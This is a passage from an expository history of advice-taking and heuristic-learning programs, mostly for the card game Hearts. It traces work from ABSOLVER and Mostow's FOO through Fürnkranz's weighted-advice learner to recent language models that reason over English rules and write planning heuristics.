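In some problems, a program can use an approximation and still be guaranteed to find an exact answer. In 1989, Mostow and Armand Prieditis described ABSOLVER, a program they wrote to derive heuristics of this kind for search problems.

In the sliding-tile puzzle, for example, a player may move a tile to a neighbouring square only if that square is blank. Without this requirement, tiles can slide over each other and the puzzle becomes easy. A tile that is two columns and one row from its place then needs three moves, and adding up these distances for all the tiles gives the total for the board. The real puzzle needs at least this many moves, because every legal solution also solves the easier puzzle.

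A search method called A* adds the number of moves already made to such an estimate of the moves still needed, and extends the path with the smallest total. If the estimate is never too high, the first complete solution A* selects is a shortest one, though a poor estimate makes the search slower. Working out the estimate can also be slow, since the program has to solve an easier puzzle for each position. ABSOLVER therefore had one group of transformations for simplifying a problem and another for speeding up the solution of the simplified version.

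This protection depends on the program keeping the exact rules to check each move and recognise a solution. The low-card rule has no such check. A Hearts player plays the card it selects, so any error in the approximation becomes an error in her play. The search through the possible endings of a trick is closer to ABSOLVER, because it also errs in only one direction, by sometimes rejecting a safe card.

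### Speed without new knowledge

In *Learning at the Knowledge Level*, Thomas Dietterich (1986) asked whether programs that only reorganise what they have been given learn anything. He used Newell's idea of the knowledge level, at which a program is described by its goals and beliefs and is assumed to know everything that follows from them. He illustrated the idea with McCarthy's Advice Taker, imagining that it had unlimited time and memory.

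Described in this way, LEX-II learns nothing. Given enough time, it could already solve any solvable integral by trying the standard operations in every order. Learning when to use each operation let it reach the same answers sooner. Dietterich calls this symbol-level learning, because only the way the program stores and uses its knowledge changes. By contrast, if a program's knowledge includes the fact that all men are mortal and a user adds that Homer is a man, the program can draw a conclusion that it could not have reached before in any amount of time.

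Dietterich suggests that all symbol-level learning consists of moving part of a test into the process that generates candidates. To sort ten numbers, a program could generate all 3,628,800 orders and test each one. If it always chooses the smallest remaining number, it needs only 45 comparisons. He counts Mostow's Hearts search as another case and credits the conversion to BAR. He mentions that some conditions allow a program to abandon an unfinished path, while others guarantee that a path will succeed, so the program should try it first. For example, if Anna has played the ace of the suit led and there is already a heart on the table, she will take points whatever the others play.

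His analysis fits the history rule well. That rule follows from the rules of Hearts, so an Advice Taker with unlimited time would already have deduced it. The same is true of the inference that somebody must be void in clubs when only one club is hidden.

Adopting the low-card rule isn't symbol-level learning as Dietterich defines it, because such learning must preserve correctness and the rule sometimes selects a card that takes points when another would not. It isn't a gain in knowledge either, because the program would have to be able to work out everything it could before and at least one thing more. A program that has replaced the definition of a trick with "play low" can no longer work out that the seven of hearts is safe under the eight. Dietterich's definition of learning explicitly excludes changes in which a program loses some knowledge and gains other beliefs.

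POLLYANNA can gain new knowledge about Hearts from a teacher's choices, because they provide evidence about which simplifications of its theory do the least harm. Simplifying the theory does not by itself give the program new information about the game. Ellman therefore describes POLLYANNA's learning both as an improvement in operationality and as learning at the knowledge level.

An ideal chess player who knows the rules also knows the best move in every position, and so could learn nothing from advice. A Hearts player with unlimited time to think still couldn't see an opponent's hidden cards, and the rules don't determine which legal card the opponent will play. An adviser who has watched many games may know something about how people choose, and that would be new information even to a perfect reasoner.

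Dietterich himself found the knowledge-level description unsatisfying for players with limited time, because it implies that a chess grand master has gained no knowledge since learning the rules. He divided the grand master into two systems, one that could in principle search through every game and one that stores patterns for recognising good and bad positions. The second gains knowledge as the player studies. If one divides a Hearts program in the same way, the part that chooses cards gains knowledge when BAR gives it the history rule, even though the rule was already implicit in the definitions BAR started from.

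## Repairing advice that fails in play

A program can convert a piece of advice exactly and still lose points by following it, because advisers leave exceptions unsaid. Frederick Hayes-Roth, Philip Klahr and Mostow worked on this problem in a two-year project at the RAND Corporation, which treated advice as provisional. Hayes-Roth (1980), in *Knowledge Acquisition, Knowledge Programming, and Knowledge Refinement*, explains that a person first gave the machine enough concepts, constraints and heuristics to reach a minimal level of performance. Experience would then show where that knowledge needed refining.

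According to RAND's *Advice-Taking and Knowledge Refinement*, learning begins when behaviour has an unexpected or undesirable outcome. An outcome can be one without being the other. A Hearts player who takes one heart to avoid something worse expects the undesirable result, so she has nothing to explain. If she leads a dangerous card expecting trouble and none comes, the result is good, but her prediction was wrong. A program can detect that error only if it records what it expected as well as its score.

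### A plan to force out the queen

One piece of Mostow's Hearts advice, to lead spades to force out the queen, shows how a learner could use such a record. Opponents must follow suit, so each spade trick uses up one of the spades held by whoever has the queen. Eventually the queen is the only one left, and its holder has to play it. A program could turn the advice into a short plan:

1. Check that an opponent still has the queen of spades.
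2. Lead a spade at every opportunity.
3. Stop when the queen appears.

The plan supports two predictions: the queen will come out, and an opponent will take it. Only the second protects the player's score.

Suppose a program plays Anna's hand in the three-player game and leads first. Anna has the king, nine and four of spades. Ben has the queen, ten, six and two, and Clara has the other six. The first three tricks go like this, all in spades:

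| Trick | Anna leads | Ben plays | Clara plays | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nine | Six | Eight | Anna wins, no points |
| 2 | Four | Two | Three | Anna wins, no points |
| 3 | King | Queen | Jack | Anna wins, 13 points |

Ben still had the ten on the third trick, so he didn't have to play the queen. He played it because the king would beat it. The first prediction came true and the second failed, although the program had followed the advice at every lead. An experienced adviser would never have led the king there, but the advice didn't mention kings.

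### Finding the faulty assumption

The score tells the program only that the round went badly. To find out why, it can compare the failed prediction with the reasoning behind it. Anna took the queen because she won the trick, and she won because her king was the highest spade. The prediction that an opponent would take the queen therefore needed a condition that the plan had left out:

leads(me, c), plays(x, queen), lower(c, queen) → not takes(me, queen)

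Here c is the spade Anna leads and x is an opponent. The nine and the four satisfy lower(c, queen), but the king doesn't. A physician using TEIRESIAS could trace an error in a similar way, but had to recognise it first. In Hearts, the program could detect this error itself by checking who takes the queen.

The program should also check whether it was just unlucky. When Anna led the king, six spades were hidden from her. If the holder of the queen plays it under the king, the other opponent takes the trick only if the ace is their only spade. If every arrangement of the hidden cards is equally likely, the chance of that is about 2.5%, so the lead was a mistake rather than bad luck.

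A second assumption was false. Ben had three other spades, so forcing out his queen would have taken four spade tricks, and Anna had only two spades below it. This would have defeated the plan even if she had kept the king back, though it was not why she took the thirteen points.

Plans can also fail because the situation changes between planning and acting. For example, Anna may lose the lead, and Ben may throw the queen on a club trick before she regains the lead. Leading spades would then serve no purpose. Other failures come from events that no planner could have predicted or prevented, so the program has no reason to change anything in response.

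Diagnosing a failure is easier in Hearts than in poker, where a player who folds keeps their cards hidden. Hearts players eventually play every card, so a program that remembers the round can reconstruct all three hands. But a repair based on those hands may be useless during play. The rule "Don't start this plan if the queen's holder has four or more spades" would have prevented the failure, but Anna cannot see how many spades Ben has. The program would have to make the repair operational, as it did with the original advice.

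### Three ways to change the plan

The program could narrow the plan's conditions to allow only leads of spades below the queen. This stops Anna from leading the king but leaves it as her only spade. If Clara later leads a low spade, Anna has to play the king, and Ben can then play the queen, giving Anna the same thirteen points on a different trick.

A better condition would keep her from starting the plan without enough low spades. Suppose all of Anna's spades are below the queen, she regains the lead whenever she needs it, and the queen's holder keeps it for as long as possible. Her own leads then force it out with these probabilities:

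| Spades in Anna's hand, all below the queen | Chance of forcing out the queen |
|---|---|
| 3 | 7% |
| 4 | 38% |
| 5 | 83% |
| 6 | 99% |
| 7 | 100% |

If the program required certainty, it would wait for seven low spades. A player is dealt at least seven spades without the ace, king or queen about once in 230 deals, and at least five about once in 15. A program that allowed some failures could therefore use the advice far more often, but the advice doesn't specify which threshold to choose.

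The program could also correct a belief. The plan assumed that the queen's holder would keep it until nothing else was left, but Ben played it at the first chance to give it to someone else. The corrected belief is useful outside this plan. When the program has the queen and another player leads the king, it should consider playing the queen, as Ben did.

Another possibility is to get rid of the king before leading spades. Anna could discard it on a trick in a suit she no longer has, or play it under the ace. But with only the nine and four left, she would still have only about a 1% chance of forcing out the queen by herself, so it is better not to try with this hand. The extra step would make much more sense with a king and five low spades.

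These repairs require different kinds of knowledge. The program could have worked out before playing that a king beats a queen, because that follows from the definition of a trick. A program that can deduce such an exception may still not look for it until something goes wrong. But the rules don't determine when Ben will choose to play the queen, so the program must learn that from experience or an adviser.

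### Learning from refutations

In 1983 Hayes-Roth proposed a more general set of repairs. He treats a belief as a theory that predicts what an action will do, assuming the situation has certain features. When a prediction fails, the learner can restrict when the theory is used or weaken its prediction.

He based this on work by the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who studied how mathematicians respond to counterexamples. Lakatos's main example is a formula for solids with flat faces, in which V, E and F are the numbers of corners, edges and faces:

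V − E + F = 2

A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But a cube with a smaller cube hollowed out of its interior has twice as many of each, which gives 4. A well-known proof that the formula always gives 2 begins by removing one face and stretching the remaining surface flat. The proof assumes this is always possible, but it fails for the hollow cube because the inner and outer surfaces are separate. A mathematician can exclude hollow solids by definition, limit the formula to a safe class of solids, or make the assumption an explicit condition.

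Anna's plan resembles the formula, and the reasoning behind her prediction resembles the proof. Hayes-Roth names five repair methods: retraction, exclusion, avoidance, assurance and inclusion. Here is one way to apply them to her plan:

| Method | Revised belief about leading spades | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Retraction | It brings out the queen, but I may be the one who takes it. | The program still doesn't know when to lead spades. |
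| Exclusion | It works, except when I hold exactly the king, nine and four. | The program will make the same mistake with the king, eight and four. |
| Avoidance | It works if I never lead a spade above the queen. | The program may be left with a dangerous king. |
| Assurance | It works if I first make sure I have enough low spades. | The program may seldom be able to use the plan. |
| Inclusion | It works in the kinds of hands where it has worked before. | The program needs a record of successes and a way to recognise similar hands. |

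All five repairs are consistent with the failed trick, so that trick alone doesn't show which is best. Exclusion changes the least and is probably the worst, because the program learns almost nothing from the failure. Avoidance generalises better because it uses the explanation that any spade above the queen would have caused the same trouble. To choose between avoidance and assurance, the program would need to know how often each leads to a good result.

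Hayes-Roth notes that repairs also produce new concepts useful to the learner. In this example, the program acquires the concept of a spade below the queen. The rules of Hearts rank the cards without grouping these ten together, but a player can use the group to decide which spades to keep or throw away. A program that forms concepts through repair could extend its own vocabulary, unlike Waterman's poker program, but only by combining terms it already has.

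### Which parts ran as programs

The project's publications describe both working methods and plans for future ones. RAND's 1978 *Machine methods for acquiring, learning, and applying knowledge* describes a plan to address the problems that limited systems based on expert knowledge. In 1979, Mostow and Hayes-Roth were still implementing FOO, the part of the project that became a working program.

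FOO did not diagnose failures or repair the advice that led to them. Hayes-Roth presented his five methods as proposed techniques, so they suggest what a learning program might do but are weaker evidence that any program had done it. He called them the first analytical methods for constructing new knowledge, which is a strong claim because Gerald Sussman's HACKER had already corrected its own plans for stacking toy blocks by analysing why they failed.

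Turning a repair into a program is difficult even when the diagnosis is correct. The program has to keep the assumptions behind each prediction so that it can check them later. If FOO's user had replaced "not the highest" with "low" and kept only the final rule, nothing would show that this replacement had caused a later failure. A stored derivation would help the program search for the cause, but in a derivation of 100 steps, many steps could be at fault.

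CASTLE, a later chess program, made explicit predictions about future actions and abilities and learned when they turned out to be wrong. Related work at Northwestern University gave the learner a model of its own planning and execution, so that it could look for faults there as well as in its beliefs about the world. For example, a chess player who checks only for attacks by the piece that has just moved will miss an attack by a rook that the move uncovers. The player may already know how rooks move, so they need to change how they look for threats rather than learn another fact about rooks.

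Such failures are easier to detect in chess because both players can see the whole board. In Hearts, a false belief about an opponent's hand may not affect any visible card until several tricks later. By then, the program may have made other decisions based on that belief, and it has to separate their effects from those of the original mistake.

### Sharing the work with an adviser

Hayes-Roth also discusses the relative advantages of people and machines in building intelligent systems. In the queen example, starting from a person's advice saves the program much searching. Without it, the program would have to try many strange sequences of leads before finding that repeated spades can force out a particular card, while an adviser can explain the idea in one sentence.

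The same adviser would find it much harder to list every exception in advance. They would have to think of the ace and king, the number of low spades, the risk of losing the lead, and the chance that someone discards the queen on another suit. A program can check its stored assumptions after every trick. After losing thirteen points, it could prompt the adviser to choose between not leading the king and getting rid of it first, which is more useful than asking what else it should know.

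The adviser or the program must still decide when to make a repair. Unlike a mathematical theorem, a heuristic is not refuted by one counterexample. With five low spades, Anna's plan fails to force out the queen about 17% of the time even when everything else goes well. If the program added an exception after every such failure, it would eventually stop using a plan that usually works, but if it dismissed every failure as bad luck, it would go on leading the king. To avoid both errors, it has to track how often the advice helps and in what circumstances.

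## A Hearts player that learned how much weight to give each piece of advice

In 2000, Fürnkranz and colleagues presented a Hearts program that kept this kind of record. They used 11 pieces of advice in the executable form that Mostow had derived with FOO in his thesis, without changing their content. They knew of no earlier program that had used this advice to play Hearts, although the thesis was nineteen years old.

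### What the executable advice left open

Six of the 11 pieces propose cards. One of these, to get rid of all the cards of a suit, doesn't specify which suit, so Fürnkranz and colleagues turned it into four rules. That makes nine rules in all:

| Rule | Cards it proposes |
|---|---|
| Avoid taking points (search) | Any card certain to take no points on this trick |
| Avoid taking points (low card) | Any card below the highest so far, if the trick has points |
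| Flush the queen | Any spade, when leading, until the queen of spades appears |
| Safely flush the queen | Any spade below the queen, in the same situation |
| Get the lead | Any card that takes the current trick |
| Get void (four rules, one for each suit) | Any legal card of the suit, when leading or when void in the suit led |

The other five pieces describe the state of the game. With them, the program can work out whether the queen of spades is in its hand or has already appeared, how many cards of each suit have gone, and whether an opponent is void in a suit. It detects voids by noticing when an opponent fails to follow suit and by counting the suit's cards.

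The advice doesn't connect these facts to a choice of card. For example, the program can detect that Ben has no clubs, but none of the nine rules forbids leading a club.

The rules that propose cards don't determine which card to play either. When the program leads, the four rules about getting void together propose its entire hand. On other tricks, two rules may propose entirely different cards, or one may propose all of another's cards and more. Fürnkranz and colleagues therefore describe the rules as a "plausible move generator" rather than a way to find the single best move.

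### Adding up the votes

A simple program can use all nine rules by giving each rule one vote for every card it proposes. It plays the card with the most votes and breaks ties at random. Fürnkranz and colleagues used such a program as their benchmark. This program ignores the advice that describes the state, because every vote counts the same in every situation.

Their learning program gives the votes different weights. It has nine weights for each abstract state, a combination of facts about the queen, the voids and so on. For each card, it adds up the weights of the rules that propose it, then plays the card with the highest total.

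Suppose Anna is on lead with the king and four of spades, the nine of clubs and the six of hearts. An opponent has the queen of spades, and nobody has shown a void. The search finds no card certain to be safe, and "get the lead" yields no card because there is no trick to take yet. The weights here are invented: 0.7 for safely flushing the queen, 0.5 for flushing it with any spade, and 0.4, 0.6 and 0.3 for getting void in spades, clubs and hearts.

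| Card | Rules that propose it | Votes | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four of spades | Flush the queen, safely flush the queen, get void in spades | 3 | 1.6 |
| King of spades | Flush the queen, get void in spades | 2 | 0.9 |
| Nine of clubs | Get void in clubs | 1 | 0.6 |
| Six of hearts | Get void in hearts | 1 | 0.3 |

Both methods select the four of spades. Nobody had to tell the program to prefer safe spades, because a spade below the queen fits both rules about flushing out the queen, while the king fits only one.

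But suppose Anna leads again later, with the four gone and nothing else changed. Both methods now select the king, by two votes to one or by 0.9 to 0.6. She took thirteen points by leading the king in the plan to force out the queen. The weights could prevent this lead only if getting void in clubs outweighed the king's two rules combined. The program must also use the same weights for both leads, because the abstract state leaves out the player's own cards.

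### How the weights change

A weight is an estimate of how well the game will turn out if the program follows the rule in that state, from 0 for the worst possible score to 1 for the best. After each trick, the program adjusts the weights of the rules that proposed the card it played:

new weight = w + 0.1 × (w′ − w)

Here w is the rule's weight in the state where the program chose the card, and w′ is the same rule's weight in the state at the next trick. If w is 0.70 and w′ is 0.60, the new weight is 0.69. After the last trick, the actual result of the game replaces w′.

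This is a simple form of temporal-difference learning, in which a program corrects each estimate using the one that follows it. Only the final update uses the real score, so a result affects the weights for earlier tricks gradually over many games.

Fürnkranz and colleagues built two versions. The first stores its weights in a table. Its abstract state consists of nine yes-or-no facts, one about the queen and one per suit for each of the two opponents. That gives 2⁹, or 512, states with nine weights each, for a total of 4,608 weights. They left out the four counts of cards played because each can have 14 values, so including them would have multiplied the number of states by 38,416.

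The second version is a small neural network that does include the counts. It has 17 inputs for the facts about the state, a middle layer of 13 units, and nine outputs for the weights. It has only 338 connections, but each one affects the weights in many states. Fürnkranz and colleagues used a publicly available LISP program for the network, with its default settings.

The learned weights could partly make up for the missing instruction about voids. If leading clubs usually goes badly when Ben has none, the weight for getting void in clubs should fall in the states where he is void. But the same rule also applies when the program discards a club on someone else's lead, which is often a good move. The abstract state doesn't include who is leading, so one weight covers both situations.

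### The tournaments

The table version started with equal weights, so at first it played exactly like the voting program. Fürnkranz and colleagues trained it against two players who chose legal cards at random. After 1,000 games it was doing worse than the voting program, but it then improved steadily until about 10,000 games. The network learned more slowly but ended up playing slightly better.

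They also trained three copies of the network against one another, starting from different random weights. Each copy then played 100,000 games against the voting program and a random player, without learning any further. These are the average points per game, and fewer is better:

| Player | First learner's tournament | Second learner's tournament | Third learner's tournament |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner | 3.86 | 3.45 | 3.59 |
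| Voting program | 4.17 | 4.36 | 4.26 |
| Random player | 6.90 | 7.22 | 6.97 |

The learners' leads over the voting program ranged from 0.31 to 0.91 points. With so many games, even the smallest lead is very unlikely to be due to luck. The learners differed only in their training, so the size of the lead depended a good deal on how that training happened to go.

Most of the improvement over random play came without any learning. On average, the voting program took 2.8 fewer points than the random player, and the learners took 0.6 fewer than that. So FOO's advice was useful even without information about which pieces mattered most. This is the clearest evidence in any of these studies that Mostow's conversions helped a program play, although random play is a very low standard.

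The order of the players affected the scores too. In an earlier test against two identical voting programs, the one that played immediately after the learner did much worse than the one immediately before it. Fürnkranz and colleagues therefore made the learner's opponents swap seats halfway through each tournament.

### Why following the best rule did worse

In preliminary experiments by Fürnkranz and colleagues, the program did worse when it followed the rule with the highest weight than when it added up the rules' votes. Following the highest-weighted rule should work best if each weight correctly predicts the result of following its rule. They suggest that these estimates are too uncertain for the program to rely on one rule, and that the program cannot treat the weights as independent of each other.

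The training method treats the rules as independent anyway. Each rule's weight is an estimate of the result of following it, but the program chooses cards by adding the weights, and the sum doesn't predict anything in particular. Two rules with weights of 0.4 each outweigh one with a weight of 0.7, even though the single rule has the better estimated result.

A related limitation is that no rule can count against a card. The results lie between 0 and 1, so weights that start in this range stay there, and even a terrible rule adds something to the total of every card it proposes. Fürnkranz and colleagues compare their program with HOYLE, Susan Epstein's game-playing system, which also combines advice by voting. HOYLE's advisors can vote for or against a move, but each vote applies to a single move.

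The scale may also have kept the weights close together. If it ran from 26 points at worst to minus 10 at best, an average of seven points would correspond to a weight of 0.53 and an average of four to 0.61. With weights this close, two rules would almost always outweigh one, so the learner would seldom disagree with the voting program. This would help explain the learner's modest advantage.

Fürnkranz and colleagues give another explanation, that the advice itself limited how much their learners could improve. They infer this because the learners reached almost the same level under various kinds of training. The advice had gaps on shooting the moon and the jack of diamonds, which mattered because both affected the scores. They were not aiming to build a strong player and did not try to add advice or tune the learning method. In some runs the network became slightly worse after reaching its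 best level, and they could not explain why.

### Changing the rules as well as their weights

Diana Gordon of the Naval Research Laboratory and Devika Subramanian of Cornell University had already combined advice with learning in *Multistrategy Learning*, a 1993 special issue of *Informatica*. Their program itself converted the advice into rules, then changed those rules through learning.

In one of their tasks, an agent has to escape a pursuer that is faster but turns less easily. Both lose speed when they turn, but only the pursuer's loss is permanent. The advice is to slow the pursuer down if its speed is high and avoid it if its speed is low.

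The agent controls only its own turning, so "slow the pursuer down" is not operational. The program works backwards from this goal until it reaches something the agent can do:

1. The pursuer slows down if it turns hard.
2. If it is chasing the agent at close range, it copies the agent's turns.
3. The agent can turn hard.

The result is a rule to turn hard when the pursuer is fast and close. FOO needed a user to choose each step, but this program doesn't because it follows every applicable rule backwards. This is practical partly because the theory is small. It contains ten general rules about movement, such as that something on your right is no longer ahead of you if you turn left, and a few more about the task. Gordon and Subramanian warn that the time needed could grow exponentially with larger theories.

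Words such as "high" and "close" still need numbers. The program first divides the range of each quantity simply, for example in half, and a genetic algorithm then improves the rules. The algorithm keeps 100 sets of rules, tests them in simulated chases, and produces new sets by combining and randomly altering the successful ones. Each rule also has a strength that changes with the results. When several rules apply, stronger rules are more likely to determine the action.

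The advice helped even before this refinement. At moderate difficulty, the agent escaped about twice as often as one that acted at random, and at the highest difficulty about ten times as often. About ten generations of refinement then doubled the success rate. On this task, the advice mainly saved learning time. The genetic algorithm reached a 60% success rate 3.5 times faster with advice than without it, but after 65 generations there was no longer a significant difference.

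On a second task, steering between obstacles to a target, following the advice succeeded 90% of the time with one obstacle, compared with 0% for random actions. With more than about 80 obstacles, the advice made no difference. Gordon and Subramanian conclude that a program should also learn when advice is useful and add the missing conditions to it. After the researchers adjusted some of the numbers by hand, the same rules, without genetic refinement, got a real robot past three boxes and across a room about a third of the time.

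This method can repair more faults than changing weights can. If "safely flush the queen" used the wrong cut-off, a genetic algorithm could move the cut-off, but Fürnkranz's learner could only give the whole rule less weight. However, repeated alterations may leave rules that the adviser no longer recognises and will therefore find hard to correct.

*Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (Li, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) applies evolution to program code. Language models write and modify two kinds of code: a search method for any game, and heuristics for each particular game, derived from that game's rules. The system tests new heuristics with a fixed search method, because a mediocre search can look strong when it has an accurate heuristic. Fürnkranz and colleagues faced a similar problem in assigning credit when several rules had proposed the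 same card. For games with hidden information, Li and colleagues' system also checks that the code that guesses the hidden state doesn't read it, so a heuristic can't succeed by using data that a player wouldn't have.

### Later Hearts programs

By the early 2000s, Nathan Sturtevant had written a Hearts program that relied mainly on search. It generated random deals of the hidden cards that fit what it had seen, searched each deal as though all the hands were visible, and played the card with the lowest average score. According to the University of Alberta, it averaged 5.16 points per hand in a 90-game tournament in 2003, compared with 6.98 for the commercial program Hearts Deluxe.

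FOO's search procedure rejected a card if it carried any danger, however unlikely. Averaging over deals corrects this weakness because a danger that arises in few deals adds little to a card's average penalty.

*Learning To Play Hearts* (Sturtevant and White, 2006) describes a player that learned to beat this program by about one point per hand. Like Samuel's, the player judges a position by a weighted sum of features. Sturtevant and White wrote simple features by hand, such as "we have the lead" or "the player with the queen has no other spade", and their program combined them. Sixty features about the queen of spades became 1,830 with pairs included, 34,280 with threes and 523,685 with fours.

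When the task was only to avoid the queen, the program needed combinations of three or four features to beat the search program. With single features or pairs, it lost. The feature that best predicted avoiding the queen combined three facts: the player has the lead, the player has exactly one spade below the queen, and the queen's holder has no other spade. Leading that spade then guarantees that someone else takes the queen. The advice "flush the queen" doesn't include these conditions, which the program found without an adviser.

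But a player at the table can't see whether the queen's holder has another spade. Sturtevant and White trained their program with all the hands visible and intended it for use on random deals. They also left out shooting the moon, which the earlier search program had been poor at preventing.

They describe the player by Fürnkranz and colleagues as only a minor improvement over the advice it started with. Its advantage was 7% to 21% of the points taken, not so different from their own advantage of roughly 15%. The more important difference is that they beat a strong search program, whereas Fürnkranz's learners beat an unweighted vote.

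Search over random deals can produce plans that depend on cards a real player can't see. For example, the program may plan to lead a club next if Ben has the ace of clubs and a diamond if he doesn't, and count on the better result in both cases. Green's QA3 produced a plan with the same fault when it could not determine which of two places a robot would reach.

Rebstock, Solinas and colleagues (2024) avoid this in *Transformer Based Planning in the Observation Space with Applications to Trick Taking Card Games* by searching through what the player might observe, without dealing out the hidden hands. A small transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, learned from self-play to use everything the player has seen so far to predict the next card the player will see. They report that the method gave a new best result in Hearts, where the leading program had been xinxin, which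 searches random deals.

Hand-written rules can still do well against weaker search. *AI approaches*, a student project at Carleton College by Nwike, Lefevers-Scott and Boyle, describes several Hearts programs, including one with about 20 rules drawn from research into high-level play. It tries to run out of a suit so that it can throw away dangerous cards. World of Card Games' *When AI Learned to Play Hearts* (2025) reports that this program won more than half of the games. The website had given the students 5,000 games for another program, which looked for similar past positions and copied what had worked in them.

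A much simpler program also beat both the search program and the one that copied past games. It always tried to play the highest card below the best one on the table. This rule is close to the one Ellman's student worked out from the seven of hearts, and it saves the low cards that FOO's version would have used up.

One student project is too little evidence to conclude, as World of Card Games does, that traditional methods beat sophisticated ones. The project's search was shallow, which Nwike and colleagues blame on its limit of three seconds to choose each card. The successful program also depended on people for the part that Fürnkranz and colleagues had left to learning. The students wrote its rules directly into the code, so they had to decide what it should do when two rules favoured different cards.

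## How far language models can act on stated advice

A language model is a neural network trained to continue text and then to follow instructions. Anyone can type the Carleton students' Hearts rules or the void-suit advice into one in English, without knowing how the network represents suits or voids. This meets two of the conditions McCarthy set in 1958. The adviser needs little knowledge of the program's insides and can write in plain language, which is easier than the formal sentences he had in mind. The program is much less certain to draw the right conclusions from the advice and act on them.

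### Drawing conclusions from rules in English

Clark, Tafjord and Richardson (2020), in *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language*, present their work as a continuation of the Advice Taker. They thought the need for a formal notation had held that project back, so they gave a network facts and rules as English sentences and asked it whether another sentence was true.

In one example, Bob is big and round. Big people are rough, rough people are green, and anyone who is both young and round is kind. Concluding that Bob is green takes two steps. The test counts anything that doesn't follow from the sentences as false, so "Bob is kind" is false. It would become true if an adviser added that Bob is young.

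A program generated thousands of these small theories at random, worked out the answers by logic and turned everything into English with templates. Clark and colleagues then trained RoBERTa, a language model of the time, to answer the questions. It scored about 99% on new questions of the kind it had practised. They also tested it on longer chains of reasoning than it had seen in training:

| Longest chain in training | Accuracy on two-step questions | Accuracy on five-step questions |
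|---|---|---|
| No steps (the answer is stated) | 34% | 11% |
| One step | 37% | 12% |
| Two steps | 99% | 37% |
| Three steps | 99% | 98% |

Guessing would score 50%. The low scores probably come from networks that had learned to treat a sentence as false if they couldn't prove it in a few steps, which gives the wrong answer whenever the proof is longer. What the network learned from three-step examples carried over to longer chains. Clark and colleagues claim only that the network gives the same answers as a formal reasoner, and leave open whether it reasons. The network also needed someone to supply each question, whereas McCarthy wanted a program that would draw the obvious conclusions unprompted.

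RoBERTa needed tens of thousands of training examples, but current models can use rules that first appear in a prompt, including rules that support only probable conclusions. In *STOCKTAKE*, Deb and Krishnan (2026) had four models manage the stock of a simulated electronics importer for 26 weeks. The prompt described how the simulation worked but gave no advice on strategy. The models had only noisy signs, such as ships' waiting times, of six hidden conditions, which included port congestion and the health of a supplier. Each week a model had to place an order and explain it in writing.

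The four models identified between 84% and 88% of the hidden problems, usually in the week the problem began. The earlier study tested long chains of deduction. This task is closer to what a Hearts player does when she infers from the cards played that an opponent is probably void in a suit.

### Turning advice into something that runs

A correct conclusion still has to lead to an action. In *Language and Experience* (2025), Colas, Mills and colleagues built a program that learns simple video games partly from advice written by earlier players. The games consist of coloured squares, and a new player has to discover what each colour does. The program represents each guess about the rules as a small piece of game code, which it can run to test its plans in a simulated version of the game before it moves.

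A game with five kinds of object allows more than 10²⁰ sets of rules, so the program keeps 20 candidates and revises them as it plays. It judges each candidate by Bayes' rule:

P(T | E, L) ∝ P(E | T) × P(L | T) × P(T)

T is a candidate set of rules, E is the program's own experience and L is the advice. The last term of the formula favours simple rules. A language model supplies P(L | T), the probability that a player who believed T would have written that advice.

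Suppose the advice is to stay away from yellow, and two equally likely candidates differ only in whether yellow is deadly. If the language model assigns the message 20 times as much probability when the player believes yellow is deadly, the odds become 20 to 1 in favor of the deadly version. If the program later touches yellow and survives, P(E | T) for that version falls to almost nothing, and the program abandons the advice.

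FOO kept an instruction and rewrote it until a player could follow it. The program by Colas and colleagues instead infers the fact that would have led someone to give the instruction, and a planner then decides how to act on that fact. They report that advice helped both people and the program have fewer risky encounters and make important discoveries sooner. But people had set the vocabulary of possible rules beforehand, as Waterman did for poker, so advice about anything outside it would not support any rule.

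Language models can also write the procedure themselves. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, tried this on planning problems in which the whole situation is visible and every action has a certain result. Their planner always continues from the state that seems closest to the goal, and a heuristic estimates how many actions remain. They obtained one heuristic for each type of problem:

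1. They gave a model a formal description of the problem type, two sample tasks, heuristics for two other problem types, details of the planner's code and a checklist of common mistakes.
2. The model wrote 25 heuristics as Python functions.
3. The planner tried each function on 99 training tasks, with five minutes for each task, and they kept the function that solved the most.
4. They tested that function on 90 new tasks, which were generally much larger. In a puzzle about stacking blocks, the largest training task had 29 blocks and the largest test task had 488.

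The function selected for the blocks puzzle, written by the model DeepSeek R1, estimates the work left by adding one for each misplaced block and two for every block above it. Suppose a stack has A at the bottom, then C, then D, and both A and C are misplaced. A contributes five and C contributes three, so the estimate is eight. This counts D twice, although D may need to move only once. The function can therefore overestimate the work left, but it still directs the planner towards the blocks in the way.

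These are the results over eight problem types:

| Heuristic | Planner | Tasks solved out of 720 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Pyperplan | 120 |
| FF, a widely used general heuristic | Pyperplan | 243 |
| Written by DeepSeek R1 | Pyperplan | 373 |
| Best of six general heuristics | Fast Downward | 324 |
| Learned by a specialised statistical method | Fast Downward | 371 |

Pyperplan is a slow planner meant for teaching, while Fast Downward is the basis of the planners that won the most recent international competition. The model's heuristics therefore did well despite running on the slower planner. But their results were uneven, and on a puzzle about painting floor tiles they solved four of 90 tasks, while the best general heuristic solved 14. Generating all 200 functions with DeepSeek R1 cost about six dollars.

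Unlike FOO's rules, DeepSeek R1's functions come with an explanation but no derivation, so the main reason to trust one is that it did well on the training tasks. As with ABSOLVER, the planner still checks every move against the exact rules, so a poor estimate only wastes time. Corrêa and colleagues also started from a formal description that people had already written, and their problems had no hidden information. They show that a model can do much of the programming in operationalization, but they don't test whether it can find a substitute for a condition that a player cannot check.

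### Stating the right action and taking another

Once FOO had produced a rule, running it was trivial. A language model, however, may write out the correct rule, correctly work out which action it calls for, and then take a different one. Researchers call this the knowing-doing gap.

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, measured it with a row of buttons that pay random rewards. Each button has its own average, which the player doesn't know. Someone who keeps pressing the best button found so far may never discover a better one. A standard remedy gives each button a score and always presses the one with the highest:

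score = average reward so far + √(2 ln t / n)

Here t is the total number of presses so far, and n is the number of times the player has pressed that button. The second term is large for buttons the player has seldom tried and infinite for those never tried. The advice is fully operational because the player can see every number in it.

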